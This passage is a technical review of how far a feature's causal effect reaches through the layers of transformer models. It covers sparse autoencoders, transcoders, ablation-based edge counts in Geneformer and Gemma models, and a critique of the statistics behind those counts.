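# How far a feature's influence reaches through the layers of a neural network

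## What does it mean for a feature to influence later layers?

A neural network processes its input through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the layers below it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the computations inside neural networks, describe the activity between layers in terms of features. A feature is a direction in that activity that represents something, such as a city, a programming language or the rhyme word a model is about to write. A feature's reach is the number of later layers in which it has a measurable effect. If removing a feature from layer 5 changes the activity in layers 6 to 9 but no later layers, its reach is four.

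"Effect" in this definition can mean several things, and an effect can travel through a network in more than one way. Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind current language models, so this section describes their parts first.

### The transformer and its residual stream

A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers) for each one. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the residual stream to a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and layers pass information to each other only through it.

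Each layer writes to the stream twice. Its attention block moves information between positions. For every position, the block computes a set of weights over that position and the ones before it, and adds in a mixture of what it reads there. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then works on each position separately. It projects the vector onto a larger number of units, the neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each, and projects the result back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer ℓ as a running sum, where x(0) is the token's starting vector:

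x(ℓ) = x(0) + [attention(1) + MLP(1)] + … + [attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)]

Whatever layer 3 wrote is still a term in this sum at layer 30, and Elhage and colleagues concluded that information persists in the stream unless a later layer deletes it. They saw hints of such deletion in certain neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, which would let them read something and write its negative. Space in the stream is also scarce. By their count, halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the layers below contain about a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

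Before a block reads the residual stream, normalisation divides the stream's vector by a measure of its overall size. The scale at which the block receives one feature's contribution therefore depends partly on everything else in the stream, which is one reason a feature's effect can fade with depth.

### Features and the dictionaries that find them

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes neurons a poor unit for describing this influence. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. Each neuron then takes part in many features. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models, since neurons with mixed meanings can also arise in networks that have enough neurons to give each feature its own.

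To find features, researchers train a sparse dictionary. The simplest kind is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites the activity at one layer as a sum of a few active features:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction and each a is the strength of that feature on the current input. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises feature activity, so nearly all the strengths are zero at any one token. The resulting dictionary is one of several workable descriptions. According to Barez and colleagues, two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features. A measured reach therefore applies to a feature in one particular dictionary, and a different dictionary might divide the same network activity differently.

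An SAE describes activity at one place. It does not describe what an MLP does to that activity, and for this researchers use transcoders. A per-layer transcoder imitates one MLP: it reads the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output. Write u(ℓ) for the residual stream as the MLP of layer ℓ reads it, and y(ℓ) for what that MLP then writes. The transcoder first computes its feature strengths with an encoder matrix E:

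a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( E(ℓ) · u(ℓ) )

JumpReLU is a function that leaves a number alone if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. A decoder matrix D then turns the strengths into a prediction of the output, leaving out constant terms:

ŷ(ℓ) = D(ℓ) · a(ℓ)

The cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Circuit Tracing*, keeps the encoder and changes the decoder. Its features still read at one layer, but they may write to the MLP outputs of that layer and of every later one. The prediction for layer ℓ therefore collects contributions from all the layers up to it:

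ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) · a(1) + D(2→ℓ) · a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ)

Training adjusts all layers together to keep the squared difference between ŷ and y small across the whole model while keeping few features active. Similar features tend to appear in successive layers, as Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) explain in *CLT-Forge*. Per-layer dictionaries list such a feature again at each layer, and a CLT is meant to avoid this repetition because it can list the feature once. However, a CLT needs many decoders. A model with L layers requires L(L + 1)/2 of them, or 351 for a model with 26 layers.

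Replacing the model's MLPs with transcoder features gives a replacement model. With the largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer language model, the replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. They excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident, so the figure does not come from easy cases, but it leaves much of the model's behaviour unexplained.

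A CLT's decoder weights show how much a feature writes to later layers of the CLT, but they don't measure the feature's effect in the original model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports the share of decoder weight that goes to later layers for every feature in two public CLTs, built on the small models Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. In all the layers examined, this share tended to be smaller the more closely a feature's reading direction matched that of a single neuron. In the original model, however, the MLP of layer 3 writes to the residual stream only once, at layer 3. When a layer 3 CLT feature writes to layer 10, it stands in for something the original model's layer 10 wrote, which the CLT has learned to predict from the earlier feature. The original model may have taken several intermediate steps to produce that output, and the decoder would look the same.

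### Direct and total effects

Suppose feature A is in an early layer, feature C is in a late one, and feature B is between them. A may affect C directly, through the residual stream or attention, and it may also affect B, which then affects C. The direct effect is the part that passes through no other feature. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defines it as the change in the outcome when the cause is changed and every intermediate variable is held constant. The total effect is the change in the outcome when the intermediate variables can also respond.

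Suppose one unit of A directly raises C by 0.2. It also raises B by 0.5, and each unit of B raises C by 0.6. The route through B contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the total effect of A on C is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. Looking only at the direct effect would miss more than half of the influence. The direct effect can also overstate the total. If each unit of B lowered C by 0.4, the route through B would contribute 0.5 × (−0.4) = −0.2, and the total effect would be zero. Removing A would then leave C unchanged, even though A acts on it directly.

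Researchers usually measure a feature's total effect by intervening on the feature and rerunning the rest of the model to see what changes. In ablation, they remove the feature's contribution, which is its strength times its direction. In steering, they add the direction or strengthen it. To measure a direct effect, they also have to keep everything between the feature and the later layer at its original value during the rerun.

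The two measures differ in practice. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) compared them for whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter language model completing factual statements. For most prompts and layers, ablating the layer did less damage than the loss of its direct effect on the output would have done alone, because later layers changed their outputs in ways that offset part of the loss. Ablation would be expected to do at least as much damage as that loss, since it can also disrupt later layers.

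The example multiplies the effects along each route and then adds up the routes. *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation* (2025) sets out this standard rule for linear models, but transformers are not linear. Suppose that C also gets a bonus of 0.1 × A × B when both features are active, and that A goes from 0 to 1, taking B from 0 to 0.5. The direct route still gives 0.2 and the route through B still gives 0.3, but C rises by 0.55. The extra 0.05 cannot be assigned to either route alone. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that effects in a transformer contain an interaction term of this kind, and that it vanishes when the later computation is linear up to a constant.

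In real models the interaction term can be large enough to change conclusions. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads, the parallel units of an attention block, by their effect on the output, once with the interaction and once without it. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 on a grammar task whose paired prompts differ by a single word, but only 0.15 for GPT-2 medium on a task with less similar prompts. So claims that a given share of a feature's influence travels through one route are safest when the change is small or the model's nonlinear parts are frozen. Ameisen and colleagues take the second approach, fixing the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values from the original run so that direct effects between features add up.

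### Present, used, or visible to a tool

A claim that a feature "is still there" ten layers later could mean that its information is present in that layer, that later layers use it, or that some tool can show how it got there. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Researchers usually test whether a concept is present at a layer with a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict the concept from the layer's activity. A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the same information. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which had to judge statements as true or false under an instruction to answer deceptively. They ranked SAE features by how strongly a working truth probe relies on them, and again by how sensitive the model's answer is to them. The top features on the two lists overlapped by only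 about 12%. Ablating features on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Ablating features that only the probe favoured flipped 6%, and ablating random ones flipped 1%. When the researchers chose features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the shared features flipped 12% and the probe-only features 8.5%, so the probe-only features still affect the model's answers, but less than the shared ones.

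The opposite failure also occurs. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision transformers, which process image patches instead of words, on a counting task. In the middle layers, the patches that contain objects influence the model's answer, although a probe can barely read the count from them. In the final layers, a probe reads the count from those patches easily, but changing them no longer affects the answer, so a probe alone would place the count at the wrong depth.

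In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) built attribution graphs, which map how strongly features contribute to one another on a single prompt. They traced the graphs back from two endpoints, a probe's score for a concept and the next token. For toxicity in Gemma-2-2B, ablating the features found only in the probe's graph cut the score from about 103 to 41 and never changed the next token. Ablating those found only in the token's graph changed the token every time and barely changed the score. The separation was less clean for truthfulness, where ablating the features found only in the probe's graph changed the next token a quarter of the time. The model may still use its toxicity features to predict later tokens, since the test measured only the next one.

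A tool can also miss a route that the model uses. When Ameisen and colleagues asked their 18-layer model to abbreviate "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. They suspect that the word acts mainly by changing where attention looks, which their method holds fixed. An absent edge therefore means either that there is no influence or that the influence follows a route the method does not trace.

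### Depth in layers and distance in tokens

Reach is measured in layers, but a feature's influence can also spread along the text. Attention carries information from a feature's position to later positions in higher layers. In a language model, the influence never spreads to earlier positions, because attention at each position covers only that position and the ones before it. The distance in layers and the distance along the text are independent. A feature in layer 5 can affect a position fifty tokens later through the attention block of layer 6 alone. Another feature can affect twenty later layers, but only at its own position. A measurement taken at one position may therefore suggest that an effect has died out when attention has carried it elsewhere.

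In a single forward pass, a feature in layer 5 of a 26-layer model can influence at most 21 later layers. But each token the model generates becomes input to the first layer, so a computation can continue through the text for as long as the text goes on. Most current methods for tracing circuits explain the choice of one token, as Barez and colleagues point out, and computations that unfold over many tokens are still hard to isolate and summarise.

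The reach of a feature's influence determines how many links a researcher must find to trace a long computation. If effects last through many layers, an early feature can act directly on a late one, and a single well-measured connection may span most of the computation. If effects die out after a few layers, the information has to pass through a chain of features, and the researcher has to find every link. Losses then multiply, so a method that captures 90% of the influence at each step would retain about 35% of it after ten steps and 12% after twenty. Reach also affects which layers to examine, since a probe in layer 20 may find no trace of a feature that had its effect in layer 10.

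## How far do effects reach when a single feature is switched off?

The most direct way to measure a feature's reach is to remove the feature at its own layer and look for changes in every later layer. The most complete measurements of this kind come from models of gene expression, and comparable ones for language models are scarce. In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) removed 120 features one at a time from the 18-layer transformer Geneformer and 90 from the 12-layer model scGPT.

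Geneformer takes a single cell as input. Each token is a gene, the tokens are ordered by how strongly the cell expresses each gene, and the model learns by predicting hidden genes. Its residual stream works like a language model's, but its attention covers positions both before and after each gene, so influence can spread in both directions along the input. Its features represent processes such as DNA repair or cholesterol production.

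### From a removed feature to an effect size

For one feature and one cell, the procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model normally and save the residual stream after every layer.
2. At the feature's own layer, encode the stream with that layer's SAE to find the feature's strength.
3. Subtract the feature's contribution from the stream and leave the rest alone.
4. Run the remaining layers on the altered stream and save the stream after each of them.
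5. At each later layer, encode both the normal and the altered stream with that layer's own SAE. For every feature there, record the change: its strength after the removal minus its strength before.

Step 3 keeps the part of the stream that the SAE fails to reconstruct. If the researcher replaced the stream with the SAE's reconstruction, the later changes would reflect both the loss of the feature and the SAE's errors. Step 4 lets everything in between respond, so the result is a total effect.

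Kendiukhov repeated this for 200 cells, which gives 200 changes for each pair of an earlier and a later feature. Cohen's d, a standard measure of effect size, condenses them into one number:

d = (mean change) / (standard deviation)

Suppose that removing a DNA repair feature lowers a later cell division feature by 0.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4, so d is −0.3/0.4 = −0.75. Suppose also that the later feature falls in 170 of the 200 cells. The consistency, which is the share of cells whose change has the same sign as the average, is then 170/200 = 0.85. Kendiukhov draws an edge between two features when |d| is above 0.5 and the consistency is above 0.7, so this pair gets an edge. Kendiukhov acknowledges that both thresholds are somewhat arbitrary.

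Dividing by the standard deviation makes features on different scales comparable, but it hides how large the change is. A drop of 0.003 with a standard deviation of 0.004 also gives a d of −0.75. The paper calls its divisor a pooled standard deviation, which usually means the spread of the activations, but its algorithm tracks only the mean and variance of the changes. If the divisor is the spread of the changes, an edge means that a later feature responds consistently, even if only slightly. The two thresholds would then nearly coincide, because when changes are normally distributed, a d of 0.5 implies that about 69% of them share a sign.

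### How the counts change with depth

At each of four layers, Kendiukhov chose the 30 features that best matched known biological processes. The model's layers are numbered from 0 to 17.

| Layer of the removed feature | Edges per feature in the next layer | Edges per feature in layer 17 | Edges from all 30 features, all later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 200 | 58 | 73,769 |
| 5 | 191 | 62 | 41,684 |
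| 11 | 223 | 145 | 30,981 |
| 15 | 279 | 336 | 18,438 |

Features from layer 0 have, on average, about 200 to 215 edges per layer through layer 5. The number then declines, reaching 58 at layer 17, the last layer. The average layer-0 feature therefore has the longest reach the model allows, but it affects only 1.3% of the 4,608 features in the last layer, compared with about 4.5% in each of the first few.

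The averages also depend heavily on a few features. The most connected layer-0 feature, which represents the organisation of the Golgi apparatus (the part of a cell that packages proteins), has 8,028 edges, and the least connected has 382. The top five of the 30 features account for 42% of the layer's edges. Many features could therefore have almost no edges at layer 17, even though the average there is 58.

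The number of edges depends on more than distance. Layer-15 features have more edges two layers later than one layer later, which Kendiukhov suggests may reflect the model gathering information for its output. In scGPT, layer-0 features have 155 to 176 edges per layer through layer 6, and 114 at layer 11, the last layer. Each layer has 2,048 features, so the share they connect to falls from about 8% to just under 6%. The best-connected features are in layer 4, with about 198 edges per later layer.

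The number of edges also depends on the SAEs and the input cells. The Geneformer counts in the table come from leukaemia cells and from SAEs trained on the same kind of cell. When Kendiukhov switched to SAEs trained on a mixture of tissues, with the same model and cells, the number of edges per feature rose by 18% to 21% between most pairs of layers. With the mixed-tissue SAEs still in place, changing the input to immune, kidney and lung cells cut the number of edges per feature between layers 0 and 5 from 236 to 75. The scGPT run used those tissue cells, so the two models' counts reflect different input cells as well as different architectures.

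### What an edge does and does not establish

Subtracting a feature changes the residual stream, and the change stays there until a later layer offsets it. A later SAE with a similar direction in its dictionary will show a weaker feature, whether or not any attention block or MLP has read the change. An edge from layer 0 to layer 17 can therefore appear even if the layers in between did nothing with the feature. In one of Kendiukhov's examples, removing a layer-5 feature for DNA metabolism lowers features with the same label at layer 6 (d = −1.64) and layer 10 (d = −1.77). The subtraction may simply have persisted in the residual stream, or later layers may have read the change and responded to it.

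The procedure cannot identify direct routes either, because it measures the total effect of one feature on another. Using the mixed-tissue SAEs, Kendiukhov found that a DNA damage feature at layer 0 affects one at layer 5, and that the layer-5 feature affects a cell division feature at layer 17. The layer-0 feature also affects the layer-17 feature (d = −2.30). The paper describes this last edge as a skip connection that bypasses layer 5, but the measured effect includes whatever passes through layer 5.

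The paper calls 80% of Geneformer's edges and 65.5% of scGPT's inhibitory, meaning that d is negative and removing the first feature lowers the later one. Most neuroscientists would call such a link excitatory, since the first feature supports the second. In the remaining edges, the later feature rises when the first is removed. Some of these may be by-products of the SAEs, which keep only the 32 strongest features at each position, so when one drops out, another takes its place.

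The paper's edge totals are also inconsistent. The stated total for Geneformer is 52,116 edges, but the breakdown by source layer adds up to 164,872, and layer 0 alone exceeds the stated total. For scGPT, the stated total is 31,380 and the breakdown adds up to 102,547. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The counts per layer match the breakdown. For the average layer-15 feature, the 279 and 336 edges sum to 615, the same average as in the breakdown. So the decline with depth was measured on the larger set of edges, and a stricter count might produce a different curve.

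Kendiukhov checks the edges by comparing them with co-activation, the tendency of two features to be active together. Earlier work had relied on co-activation alone. For example, *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) links features in adjacent layers of GPT-2 small by how often they fire together, and cautions that its graph is primarily correlational. In Geneformer, between 91% and 95% of the later features that respond to ablation also appear as targets in the co-activation graph. Kendiukhov treats this as validation of both methods, but the graph contains 89% to 95% of all the features in the layers concerned, so features picked at random would overlap with it almost as much.

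The edges describe the model but provide little information about real cells. When Kendiukhov compared them with experiments that suppress individual genes, the direction of the effect agreed 56.4% of the time, against the 50% expected from guessing.

### Every active feature in one layer

Choosing features by how well they match known biology could bias the counts, so Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, removed all 4,065 features at Geneformer's layer 5 that fire often enough to measure. To limit computation, the study used 20 cells per feature instead of 200 and read only layers 6, 11 and 17. It found 694,646 edges at layer 6 (about 171 per feature), 443,381 at layer 11 (about 109) and 255,823 at layer 17 (about 63). These averages agree closely with the earlier figures for layer-5 features, which were 191 at layer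 6 and 62 at layer 17.

The exhaustive study presents its 1,393,850 edges as a 27-fold expansion over the earlier tracing, which it lists as 30 features with 52,116 edges. The 52,116 figure appears to be the earlier study's headline total for 120 features at four layers. The exhaustive study also reports a mean of 343 edges per feature, against 1,737 for the earlier work, and suggests that the smaller number of cells may explain the drop. Most of the gap disappears when its features are compared with the earlier study's layer-5 features by edges per later layer. The layer-5 features averaged 1,389 edges each over twelve later layers, or 116 per layer, while those in the exhaustive study averaged 343 over three, or 114 per layer.

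This near-match suggests that picking well-labelled features did not distort the average much. However, it missed some of the most connected features, since eight of the top 20 have no biological label. Unlabelled features are not overrepresented in the top 20, because 46% of all the features lack a label. The number of edges varies widely here too. The median feature has 284, 72 features have more than 1,000, and eight have none.

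### A rate of decay

These three counts allow a rough estimate of how fast effects fade. Between layer 6 and layer 17 the number of edges falls to 36.8% of its starting value. If the same share r disappears at each of the 11 steps, then

(1 − r)¹¹ = 255,823 / 694,646 ≈ 0.368, so r ≈ 0.087

That is a loss of about 9% per layer, and at this rate half the edges are gone in roughly 7.6 layers. The count at layer 11 fits this rate well, with a loss of 8.6% per layer before it and 8.8% after. But three points cannot establish that the decay is exponential, and the rate does not hold for the whole model. In the first study, the loss is about 10% per layer for features from layer 5 and 8% for those from layer 11, but features from layer 0 lose almost nothing for five layers and features from layer 15 gain.

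The 9% also measures how many edges are lost, not how much they weaken. An edge whose d falls from 3 to 0.6 still counts, while one that falls from 0.52 to 0.48 does not. The decline looks steeper in studies that measure strength. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) describes an experiment that swapped the part of a vision transformer's stream that encodes the depth of a scene. A swap at layer 8 kept 76% of its effect one layer later and 18% four layers later, an average loss of about 35% per layer. A swap at layer 1 kept only 12% after one layer, whereas the earliest features in Geneformer have some of the most durable effects. Steering shows a similar decline in language models, where *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports that an added direction decays exponentially over later layers.

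Another problem is that the exhaustive study used only 20 cells. If the divisor in d is the spread of the changes, a d of 0.5 is then only 2.2 standard errors from zero. Chance alone would produce a value that large about 4% of the time, and each later layer has 4,608 features to test. False edges would not become rarer with depth, so they would make the decay look slower than it is. If 30 of each feature's edges at each layer were false, the number of true edges would fall by 12% per layer. The first study offers some reassurance because it used 200 cells, which puts the same threshold seven standard errors from zero, and its counts were much the same.

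The edge counts may also be too low in the last layers. Kendiukhov's catalogue of these SAEs, *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), reports that they capture about 85% of the variance in the stream at layers 3 and 4 but only 76.8% at layer 17, and an effect in the part that the SAE misses produces no edge. Missed effects are unlikely to be the main reason for the decline, since the highest count in the first study, 336 edges per feature, is at layer 17.

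### Do features duplicate one another?

Removing a feature may also have little effect because other features carry the same information. Kendiukhov tested this by removing features from Geneformer in twos and threes and measuring the effect on features at layer 17. For three features A, B and C, the comparison is

R = |d(A, B and C removed together)| / ( |d(A)| + |d(B)| + |d(C)| )

R is 1 when removing features together has the same effect as the sum of their separate effects, and below 1 when it has less. R averaged 0.59 for seven triplets, each drawn from a single biological pathway, and is 0.74 for pairs. The paper credits the figure for pairs to the first study, but that study lists removing two features at once among the things it did not test. Still, the pairs within the new triplets give almost the same result, 0.75. Across all eight triplets, the joint effect was smaller than the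 sum in 94% of the 5,000 cases examined and larger in seven cases. Once two features were gone, removing the third typically added very little. Kendiukhov concludes that the model is massively redundant, with many features carrying copies of the same information.

The ratios do not support so strong a conclusion, because values of d need not add up even when the effects do. Suppose A and B each lower a later feature by 0.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, so that each has a d of −1. If their effects are independent and simply add, removing both lowers the feature by 0.6. The standard deviation grows only to 0.3 × √2, or about 0.42, so d is −1.41 and R is 0.71. For three such features, R is 0.58. If the divisor is the spread of the changes, effects with no redundancy would produce nearly the ratios that Kendiukhov found. The average changes before division would show whether the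 combined effect is actually smaller than the sum of the separate effects.

Another difficulty is that the three features in each triplet, taken from layers 0, 5 and 11, may lie on a single route, with A acting on B and B acting on C. Removing any one of them would then break the route, and removing the other two as well would change nothing, so R would fall towards a third. This explains the small contribution of the third feature at least as well as duplication does. If A and B were true backups, so that either was enough on its own, removing one would do almost nothing and removing both would do a great deal. R would then be greater than 1, which it almost never was.

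A language-model result gives clearer evidence that information survives ablation. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studies GPT-2 on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the model should continue with "Mary". Some features at layer 9 favour particular names. Removing one of them lowered the model's preference for the correct name by 0.67 logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities) on prompts where that feature's name was the answer. Removing fifteen together lowered the average preference from 3.71 to 3.33 logits, and 98.4% of the answers were still correct. Since each feature matters mainly for its own name, the fifteen are not copies of one signal. The remaining preference must come from other features, from activity that the SAE does not capture, or from later layers that compensate for the loss (self-repair).

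### Where along the text to measure

Studies of language models must choose the token at which to measure the effect, a choice that the Geneformer counts largely avoid by averaging over many cells. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, removed features from the middle layer of two small Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-3-1B, and measured the change in next-token probabilities using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. A feature can fire at dozens or hundreds of tokens in a test corpus, and researchers usually measure at the token where it fires most strongly.

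The token on which a feature activates most strongly depends on the SAE. Noël trained six SAEs on each model from the same random starting point, changing one training choice each time, so that a given feature began as the same direction in all six. On Gemma-2-2B, a feature activated most strongly on the same token in two of these SAEs only 13.9% of the time, compared with 3.5% by chance. Noël also matched similar features across Google's published SAEs for that model, and 30% to 48% of the matched features activated most strongly on the same token. Agreement was lower on a larger test corpus because the strongest activation could fall on more tokens.

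The choice of tokens at which an effect is measured can change the conclusions researchers draw. In Noël's measurements, 7.6% of the variance on Gemma-2-2B and 11.9% on Gemma-3-1B seemed to come from differences between SAEs in how much a particular feature matters. When Noël measured every SAE at the same tokens, those shares fell to about zero and 2.4%. A different rule for choosing the shared tokens left 6.3% on Gemma-3-1B, so the correction is less complete for that model. In an earlier analysis of 200 features, the choice among the tokens that activate a feature most strongly accounted for 67.4% of the variance, and the identity of the feature for only 16.9%. Noël could not determine what distinguishes the tokens with large effects, since position in the text and activation strength explain almost none of the variation.

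Comparisons across depths have the same problem. If a study measures layer-5 and layer-20 features at the tokens where each is most active, the text changes along with the layer. The size of the intervention changes too, because removing a more strongly active feature subtracts a larger vector from the residual stream. Dividing by the size of the removed vector reversed one of Noël's comparisons between two groups of features, raising the first group's effect from 0.68 to 1.69 times the second's.

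A feature's effect can vary in direction as well as in size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same features from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B in many prompts and compared the resulting changes in the logits. Few features shifted the logits in a consistent direction. Features involved in copying or rule-following were the least consistent, as one would expect, because their contribution depends on what the model has to copy in each prompt. Such a feature could have a large effect in every prompt and still fail a consistency threshold like Kendiukhov's, so counting edges would understate its reach.

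### Measurements by depth in language models

Noël also measured how much of a feature's effect carries over to later text. The study took 300 features from each of four layers of the 26-layer model Gemma-2-2B and compared each feature's effect on the model's prediction at the feature's own token with its effect three tokens later.

| Layer of the removed feature | Layers remaining | Effect three tokens later, relative to the effect at the feature's own token |
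|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 0.384 |
| 12 | 13 | 0.360 |
| 19 | 6 | 0.078 |
| 24 | 1 | 0.021 |

The ratio falls 18-fold from the first row to the last. Some decline is expected, because only attention can move an effect to another token and a layer-24 feature has only one attention block after it. But the decline did not follow the pattern Noël had predicted. A power law fitted to layers 12 and 19 gave 0.760 for layer 5, about twice the actual value, and 0.003 for layer 24, about an eighth of the actual value. Noël had also predicted a ratio above 0.5 at layer 5 and below 0.02 at layer 24, and both predictions failed, the second narrowly. Only the predicted order of the ratios held, and four values would fall into that order by chance about 4% of the time. Noël considers the decline well established and its mechanism unknown.

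These figures measure how far effects travel along the text. They don't show how many layers the effects reach, because all effects were read at the model's output. They do suggest that, past some point, extra layers add little to a feature's effect on later tokens. A layer-5 feature has seven more layers to act through than a layer-12 feature, but its effect is hardly any greater.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, come closest to repeating Kendiukhov's experiment in language models. They studied features that respond to a single word and its variants, removed them at nearly every layer of five models, and looked for effects in the later layers. They measured these effects with the logit lens instead of encoding the later layers with SAEs. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to the stream at an earlier layer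 to see which tokens score highest. They recorded only the change for the feature's own word, so they did not count any other effects.

In the Gemma models, removing features from almost any layer significantly changed at least one later layer. Cho and colleagues also report an average of about half for Gemma-2-2B, which appears to be the share of later layers that respond. In two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama-3.1 and a DeepSeek model, only about a third of the layers had features with any significant later effect. Cho and colleagues attribute the difference to how the SAEs were trained. But the SAEs for those two models came from a different collection, LlamaScope, which the paper did not test on Gemma, so the difference may be due to the models themselves.

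They also report that removing features from the first quarter of a Gemma model's layers causes 4 to 16 times as much total disruption downstream as removing features from the last quarter. This is weaker evidence about reach than it seems, because earlier features have more layers after them to disrupt. In a 26-layer model, a feature in the first quarter has about 22 later layers, while a feature in the last quarter has about three. If removing a feature disrupted every later layer equally, the ratio would already be between seven and nine.

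At the output, the order reverses. In Gemma-2-2B, removing a late feature lowered the logit of its word 13 to 30 times as much as removing an early one, depending on the SAE. This could be because the effects of early features fade on their way through the model. But late features may also be stronger, and Cho and colleagues did not divide the effect by the size of what they removed. Using the same detection method, Noël found fewer than half as many of these features at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B as Cho and colleagues did, but found no reason to dispute the trend with depth.

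Kendiukhov counted how many features respond at each successive layer of Geneformer, but none of these experiments does the same for a language model. Such a count is possible in Gemma-2-2B, since Google has published SAEs for all 26 of its layers. The loss of 9% per layer is an estimate for one layer of one gene-expression model, and the loss in language models could be larger or smaller.

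## Why do some effects fade with depth while others last?

How far an effect reaches depends on what each later layer does to it. A layer can preserve a change, amplify it, cancel it or turn it into something else. When the change is small, a product of matrices describes the whole process.

### A small change as a product of Jacobians

Suppose a researcher makes a small change δ(s) to the residual stream as it enters layer s and lets the model run on. To a good approximation, each layer multiplies the change by a matrix, the layer's Jacobian J. The Jacobian records how much each number leaving the layer moves when each number entering it moves slightly. The change that reaches layer t is then

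δ(t) ≈ J(t−1) · … · J(s+1) · J(s) · δ(s)

Because each layer adds its output to the stream, its Jacobian is the identity matrix plus a correction:

J(ℓ) = I + C(ℓ)

The identity I keeps the change in place. The correction C is the response of the layer's attention block and MLP to the change. For two layers, the product multiplies out to

(I + C(2)) · (I + C(1)) = I + C(1) + C(2) + C(2) · C(1)

The first term is the original change, the next two are each layer's response to it alone, and the last is layer 2's response to layer 1's response. With twenty layers there are more than a million such terms, and the effect is their sum. If each layer's response cancelled 10% of the change reaching that layer, 12% of the original would be left after twenty layers, whereas if each response added 10%, the change would grow to 6.7 times its original size.

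*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) describes what happens to a change as a product of alternating factors. Normalisation tends to shrink the change, the weight matrices can enlarge it, and no factor has to be below one. In that analysis, the algebra doesn't determine whether the product grows or shrinks on trained weights, so this remains an empirical question.

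In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed the Jacobian of every layer in three language models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correction makes up nearly all of the Jacobian in the early layers (its size is 0.96 of the whole) and much less in the late ones (0.52). Early layers therefore rework a change heavily, while late layers mostly pass it on. The researchers also multiplied all 32 Jacobians together. The product's effective rank, which measures how many directions share its total stretching, was 6.7 in a stream with 4,096 dimensions. For OLMo 3 7B, the effective rank was about 326 before training and 42 after, so the narrowing is largely learned.

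Effective rank depends on how unequally the layers stretch different directions, so a low value doesn't show that the other directions are lost. If the layers stretched seven directions a thousandfold and left the other 4,089 unchanged, the effective rank would be 7.1, although nothing had been lost. Fernando and Guitchounts therefore go too far when they conclude that only about seven directions survive Llama's layers. Their calculation also passes a single token through each layer, with no other tokens to attend to, so it leaves out any effect of attending to context.

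The directions that one layer stretches most are usually not the ones the next layer stretches most. In Llama, the overlap between the two sets is close to what chance would give. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports the same lack of alignment in two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, even though training makes every layer more expansive. Multiplying the largest stretch of each layer together would therefore greatly overstate how much a change grows.

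At least six mechanisms can shape how a measured effect changes with depth. Several produce a similar decline, so telling them apart takes a further experiment. In the table, "original outputs" are a component's outputs in the run without the ablation.

| Mechanism | Effect plotted against depth | Experiment that separates it |
|---|---|---|
| The stream grows around the feature's contribution | Absolute size stays level, but size relative to the stream falls smoothly | Enlarge the contribution at a later layer to offset the growth; the effect should return |
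| Later layers amplify the feature | The effect rises, or keeps pace with the growing stream | Hold the amplifying neurons at their original outputs; the effect should shrink |
| Later layers erase the feature | The effect drops sharply at particular layers | Hold the erasing components at their original outputs; the effect should persist |
| Other components compensate for the ablation (self-repair) | The effect on the answer shrinks while other components change more | Hold the compensating components at their original outputs; the damage should grow |
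| Thresholds absorb small changes | Small changes die out and larger ones continue | Repeat with changes of several sizes; the effects should not be proportional |
| Attention moves the information to other tokens | The effect falls at the feature's own token and appears at later ones | Measure at every later token, or block attention to the feature's token |

### The stream grows around a fixed contribution

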